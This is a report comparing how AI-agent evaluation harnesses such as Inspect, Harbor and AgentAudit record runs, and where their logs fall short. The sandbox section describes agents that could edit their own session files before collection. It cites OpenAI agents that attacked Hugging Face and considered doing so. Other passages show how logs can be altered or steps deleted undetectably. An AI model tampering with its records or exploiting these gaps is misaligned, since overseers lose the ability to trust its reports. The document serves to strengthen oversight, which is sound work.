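Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) propose a research design in *AgentAudit* for scoring an agent entirely from a record of its run. They developed it in an internship programme of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology.

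### The comparison

In the table, "optional" means the evaluator has to turn the record on or configure it. "Absent" means the harness can't make the record because it doesn't run the agent, and "undocumented" means the description of the log doesn't mention the record. Users can add their own recorders to any of these harnesses.

| Channel | Inspect | Harbor | SWE-bench | AgentAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
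| Raw model requests | Default for the first few calls and errors; otherwise optional | Optional | Absent | Default (prompt only) |
| Reasoning | Default, if available | Default, if available | Absent | Default, if available |
| Context changes | Default | Default in part; exact version optional | Absent | Undocumented |
| Configuration | Default | Default | Default in part | Default in part |
| Processor and memory limits | Default in part | Default in part | Undocumented | Undocumented |
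| File changes | Optional (snapshots) | Optional (chosen files) | Default (the patch) | Default (simulated environment) |
| Processes | Undocumented | Undocumented | Absent | Undocumented |
| Network connections | Undocumented | Optional (requests to added services) | Absent | Undocumented |
| Clock offsets | Undocumented | Undocumented | Absent | Undocumented |
| Truncation markers | Default for tool results | Undocumented | Absent | Undocumented |
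| Grader record | Default | Default | Default | Default |
| Tamper evidence | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Discarded runs | Default in part | Undocumented | Default in part | Undocumented |

The grader's record is the only one that every harness keeps by default. Harnesses are weakest at recording what an agent did beyond its printed output, such as the processes it ran and the network connections it made.

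Configuration is among the things current evaluation harnesses record best. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, Inspect stores the versions of the software packages, the git commit of the evaluation code, and whether that code had uncommitted changes. If it did, the commit alone doesn't identify what ran. An operator can change some settings during a run, such as the time limit, and the log keeps the original value and records who made each change and when. It also lists fallbacks, in which a different model answers a request. Without that list, an evaluator could credit one model with another's work.

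Harbor saves the resolved settings and a lock file with a fingerprint of each task's contents. Its record of computing resources is less complete. Harbor's *Configs* lists five policies for enforcing a task's memory figure, from guaranteeing it to ignoring it, and the default is automatic. If no memory figure is set for a task, the sandbox provider's default size applies. Two evaluators with identical settings could therefore give their agents different amounts of memory. In Anthropic's tests, resource allocation alone moved Terminal-Bench scores by 6 points.

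### A continuous transcript of an interrupted conversation

Harbor's reference agent, Terminus-2, compacts its context when space runs low. One model call summarizes the conversation. A second call, given only the summary, generates questions about anything important that seems to be missing, and a third generates answers from the full history. The agent then continues with a context made up of the task, the summary, the questions and the answers.

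By default, Harbor puts all the main agent's steps in one file and the three extra calls in separate files. The main file looks like an unbroken conversation, although the model's context was reset partway through. A reviewer could wrongly conclude that the agent ignored a warning from step 12, when the warning was no longer in its context. Harbor warns that the true conversation can't be recovered from the main file, but still recommends this format for debugging and human analysis. An optional setting starts a new file at each reset, so that every file matches what the model received. That would be a safer default for evaluations.

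Inspect keeps the full history and lists the input of each model call separately. However, its recommended compaction method uses the provider's service where one exists. UK AISI's *Compaction* explains that the provider then compresses the conversation into a provider-specific form, which a reviewer may not be able to read.

### Transcripts written inside the sandbox

Most agents on Harbor are complete products, such as Claude Code, that run inside the task's container and write their own session files there. Harbor converts these files into a transcript after the run. An agent's commands normally run with the same permissions as the agent, so a misbehaving agent may be able to edit its session files before Harbor collects them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face considered doing this, but the files they could reach were not the authoritative copy, whereas in a set-up like Harbor's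 they could be.

Terminus-2 avoids this weakness because its control loop runs outside the container. Inspect can also run agents inside the sandbox, but it routes their model requests through its own proxy and can log them outside the sandbox.

Harbor better protects evidence held by other services. A task can include extra containers, called sidecars, such as a database or a web server that logs the agent's requests. Harbor can stop the agent's container first and then copy files from the sidecar through a channel the agent can't write to. This works only if the task's author sets it up, the grader runs in a separate environment, and the sandbox provider supports several containers.

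### What survives the run

Harbor deletes the environment after each run by default, but it keeps anything saved in one designated folder and any files the evaluator listed beforehand. A failed copy doesn't fail the run, and Harbor records the failure in a manifest.

These files determine whether an evaluator can repair a faulty grader later. Harbor's "regrade" command runs a new grader on the saved files without rerunning the agent or changing the original result. It could have simplified a correction like the one to CORE-Bench. But it does not regrade a run if the new grader needs a file that nobody collected.

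Neither harness fully passes the earlier test of resuming a run from any step. Harbor can load an old conversation into a new session, but it doesn't restore the files the agent created. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* says Inspect's optional checkpoints save the agent's state, selected folders and the event history, but not the memory of running programs or effects outside the sandbox.

Discarded runs are only partly visible in logs. Inspect stores the errors that caused it to retry a run, and an evaluator who invalidates a run can add a name and reason. Retrying a whole failed evaluation creates a new log and keeps the old one, but a clean-up option for large batches deletes the logs of earlier attempts. A folder of finished logs may therefore not show how many attempts there were.

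Harbor doesn't retry runs unless the evaluator asks it to. Even then, it doesn't by default retry runs that timed out or in which the agent refused for safety reasons. This is sensible, because selective reruns inflate scores.

Inspect also keeps a history of edited scores, recording the old value, who changed it and why. This is useful among honest colleagues, but it covers only changes made through Inspect's editing functions. UK AISI documents how to load a log, change anything in it and save it again. An outside party would need a separately stored hash of the original log to detect such a change.

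### Faults in the recorder

A "default" in the table means that the harness is designed to make the record, not that it always succeeds. UK AISI published eleven versions of Inspect between 6 and 31 October 2026, and several corrected faults in the log:

| Version | Fault corrected |
|---|---|
| 0.3.277 | Recovering from an overfull context could drop the task from the recorded conversation |
| 0.3.284 | Logged model inputs and outputs could change if an agent later edited a message |
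| 0.3.286 | Agent commands could bypass the transcript |
| 0.3.286 | Some truncated logs appeared to be empty |

The fault corrected in version 0.3.284 could especially mislead investigators. If an agent's software shortened an old message at step 50, the log of step 10 could show the shortened text, even though the model had received the full message at that step.

The list of published fixes reflects well on UK AISI, since a harness with no published fixes may still have faults. But evaluators should repeat the scripted run after every upgrade. They should also check whether later fixes affect logs they already rely on, which is possible because Inspect stores its version number in its logs.

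Before version 0.3.286, editing a log or recalculating its scores could import files named in the log, so a reviewer who did either with a malicious log might have run its author's code.

### AgentAudit's broader trace

In AgentAudit, a logger saves the whole run before ten modules score the saved trace for qualities such as planning, tool choice and security. Nag and colleagues include changes in the environment's state and the correct values that the agent never sees, both of which ordinary transcripts often lack.

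Suppose an AI travel agent reports a fare of $1,000. If its tool returned $5,000, the model misreported the fare. If the tool returned $1,000 but the true fare was $5,000, the tool was wrong. An evaluator can detect the first error from the transcript alone, but must know the true fare to detect the second.

AgentAudit also distinguishes agents that recognise and refuse a malicious request from agents that are safe only because they misunderstood the task. Both would pass a test that checks only for harm, but a more capable version of an agent that misunderstood might comply.

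Its overall score is less convincing. It is a weighted average of the ten module scores, each out of 100, capped at 30 if security, execution integrity or faithfulness to tool output scores 29.9 or less. Security has a weight of 0.08, so an agent with 30 on security and 100 on everything else would score 94.4 (0.92 × 100 + 0.08 × 30). With 29.9 on security, it would score 30. A tiny disagreement between judges could therefore move an agent from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom.

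Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 came first with 95.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash last with 22.6. One of the five tested models was also the only judge and scored every trace. The weights are also uncalibrated, so the component scores are more informative than the ranking.

The approach also needs a correct value for each tool's output and an expected sequence of tool calls. Designers can supply these for a simulated travel agency, but they can hardly do so for a day-long research task, where a good agent may succeed in a way nobody expected. All ten modules read the same trace, so none can detect an action that the logger missed.

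### Why the gaps remain

UK AISI cites cost as its reason for saving only the first few raw requests. Storage for a single evaluation costs little, as the earlier estimates show, but some Inspect users run thousands of evaluations on laptops and shared disks. Turning on the full record is usually worth the expense for an evaluation that supports a public claim.

The missing process and network records probably have more to do with engineering. Harbor supports 27 types of environment, from local containers to rented cloud sandboxes. A kernel recorder needs access to the machine that hosts the sandbox, and cloud providers seldom give customers that access. Harbor would have to build and test a different recorder for many of these services, or persuade the companies to supply the data.

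Hosted models also limit what a harness can record. Terminus-2 can save the exact tokens a model received and produced, along with their probabilities, but only if the service returns them. Commercial services generally don't return all of this data.

A log may contain a customer's details, a benchmark's answers or a company's private instructions to its model. Such contents are mainly a reason to restrict who reads the log, and an evaluator can still keep a complete private copy for a limited time. If a developer trains its next model on published transcripts, that model may have seen the benchmark's answers before the test. HAL encrypts the transcripts it publishes to make this less likely.

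Kirgis and colleagues add a non-technical reason, which is that evaluators face little accountability for skipping log analysis. They want developers to routinely release logs with new models, restricting access where necessary. They also propose a public register of each benchmark's known faults, which are now scattered across papers, blogs and social media.

The SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench leaderboards have started to publish logs, as SWE-bench has. But published logs still lack whatever the harness didn't record, and when entrants submit their own transcripts, the leaderboard's operators also have to trust them to send the originals.

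### What one log entry can answer

Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* includes a short, invented example transcript with the same fields as a real one. A user asks for the current share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Two seconds later, the agent calls a tool named financial_search, which returns $185.35. Three seconds after that, the agent reports the price.

| Question | Answer from the transcript |
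|---|---|
| What did the agent ask the tool? | The price of GOOGL |
| Did it report the result accurately? | Yes, both figures are $185.35 |
| What did the model calls cost? | $0.00078, which matches the sum of the two steps |
| What other tools did it have? | Unknown |
| How long did the search take? | Unknown, because each step has only one time |
| Was $185.35 the correct price? | Unknown without a separate source |
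| Which server supplied it? | Unknown without a network record |
| Has anyone removed a step? | Unknown without a hash lodged elsewhere |

The second request's token count also seems too low. The first request contained 520 tokens and the model's reply 80, so the second request should have contained those 600 tokens plus the tool's result. It contained only 600, yet the result must have reached the model, since the model quoted the price. In a real log, the most likely explanation would be that the scaffold removed something from the first reply, such as the reasoning, before the second call. This example may simply use round numbers. Only the saved requests could show which explanation is correct.

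With Inspect's log, a reader could answer two more of the questions in the table. The entry for a model call lists the available tools, and the entry for a tool call includes its start and end times. The log would also show whether Inspect had shortened the result, but not which server supplied the price or whether the price was right.

Harbor's validator for these files checks only their form. It confirms that the steps are numbered in order from 1 and that each result refers to a known tool call. Someone could delete the final step, or delete an earlier one and renumber the rest, and the file would still pass.

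### Shared formats

Several groups are trying to make records from different harnesses comparable. Their formats describe different things:

| Format | What it describes | What it lacks for evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| ATIF | The steps of one agent's run | Standard fields for processes, network connections and clock offsets |
| OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions | Model calls, tool calls and agents in running software | Benchmark version, sandbox state, rules for excluding runs |
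| Every Eval Ever | Evaluation results and how someone produced them | A record of what happened in the environment |

ATIF is the closest thing to a working standard for transcripts. Harbor can convert the logs of several agents into it, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands. The code repository for the Go programming language, which has no special connection to Harbor, contains an implementation and describes ATIF as a solution to competing log formats.

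The format had no field for the tools available to the agent until version 1.5, and a file could not include the transcripts of sub-agents until version 1.7. Many of the format's fields are optional, so a valid file may omit them.

OpenTelemetry's conventions give standard names to the parts of a model call. They distinguish the model that the software requested from the one that answered, which corresponds to the declared and measured columns of a configuration record. They also cover token counts, stop reasons and evaluation scores. Recording the text of messages is optional, partly because it may contain personal data. Omitting the text is reasonable for a company monitoring its customers' chats, but it leaves an evaluator with timings and token counts and no transcript. The conventions had "Development" status throughout 2025, meaning that names may still change.

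Every Eval Ever, from a research group called the EvalEval Coalition, deals with a later stage. Its files record who ran an evaluation, the model, the settings and the result, and a companion file can hold the individual answers. This would help readers work out why two published scores for the same model differ. They would also need the underlying transcripts to tell whether an agent cheated.

### One standard now, or later?

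A shared format saves work. If five harnesses each have their own format and four analysis tools need to read them all, someone has to write 20 converters. With a shared format, nine are enough. A shared format also makes it easier to apply the same test for cheating to every harness, instead of comparing results from different tests.

Converters already provide some of this benefit. The analysis tool Docent can import logs from both major harnesses, as Transluce's *Harbor* and *Inspect* explain. But conversion can lose information. When Harbor turns an ATIF transcript into another agent's session format, it keeps the messages and tool calls but drops details specific to the original agent. Inspect records how many bytes it cut from a tool result. A converter could put that number in one of ATIF's extra-data fields, but another tool might not read it.

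Kirgis and colleagues consider shared formats crucial, but they also value the current variety because it keeps the community from settling too early on a poor approach. ATIF's history supports that concern. If everyone had settled permanently on version 1.4, the standard would have had no field for the tools an agent could use.

A standard can keep changing if each file is labelled with the version it follows, as ATIF files and IRIG 106 recordings are. It seems reasonable to agree now on the parts that are unlikely to change, such as identifiers, start and end times, and software fingerprints, and to leave labels for behaviour and methods of analysis for later. The most useful addition would be a required entry for every channel showing whether the harness recorded it. Without that entry, a missing field could mean either that nothing happened or that the harness wasn't recording.

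### What the rules require

Few official documents say in detail what a log should contain, and most of those that do are advice.

| Source | Force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing, serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | Commitment by companies that sign | Longer retention and samples from evaluations |
| CAISI's guidance | Advice | Documented benchmark settings and review of transcripts |
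| AISI's sandboxing guidelines | Advice | Isolation suited to the risk |
| Anthropic's requirements | Condition for certain partners | Safeguards before testing some unreleased models |

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. These providers must evaluate their models with standardised methods, document adversarial testing, and track and report serious incidents. They must also describe in their technical documentation how they evaluated the model and what they found. Separately, the Act requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, and these logs must be kept for at least six months. The logging rules cover systems in use, so they don't generally apply to a laboratory's test runs.

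The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the rules on general-purpose models. Signatories agree to keep descriptions of their evaluations and results for ten years. They also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent, these samples can be whole transcripts.

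Five samples are enough to show what a typical run looks like, but not to find rare misconduct. A random sample of five runs from AISI's July 2026 tests would have had about a 65% chance of missing all ten runs in which agents went out of scope. The code partly makes up for this by also calling for any transcripts that matter to the risk assessment, and for more random samples if the AI Office requests them. A company that has deleted its logs could not meet such a request. Neither the Act nor the code specifies channels such as network connections or clock offsets.

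CAISI's guidance in the United States, AISI's sandboxing guidelines, and the Australian Signals Directorate's recommendations on monitoring are all voluntary. CAISI's guidance includes the advice on cheating discussed earlier and a January 2026 draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2. AISI's guidelines treat the tools a model can use, its access to the host machine, and its access to the network as separate aspects of isolation. An evaluator could add a line for each to the configuration record.

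Anthropic's requirements of August 2026 bind fewer people than a law would, but they can take effect sooner because outside partners that don't comply can't test the unreleased models the requirements cover. A developer could similarly require network records or a register of runs as a condition of access. The developer would have less influence over evaluators who test released models through its public service, and none over those who download a model and run it themselves.
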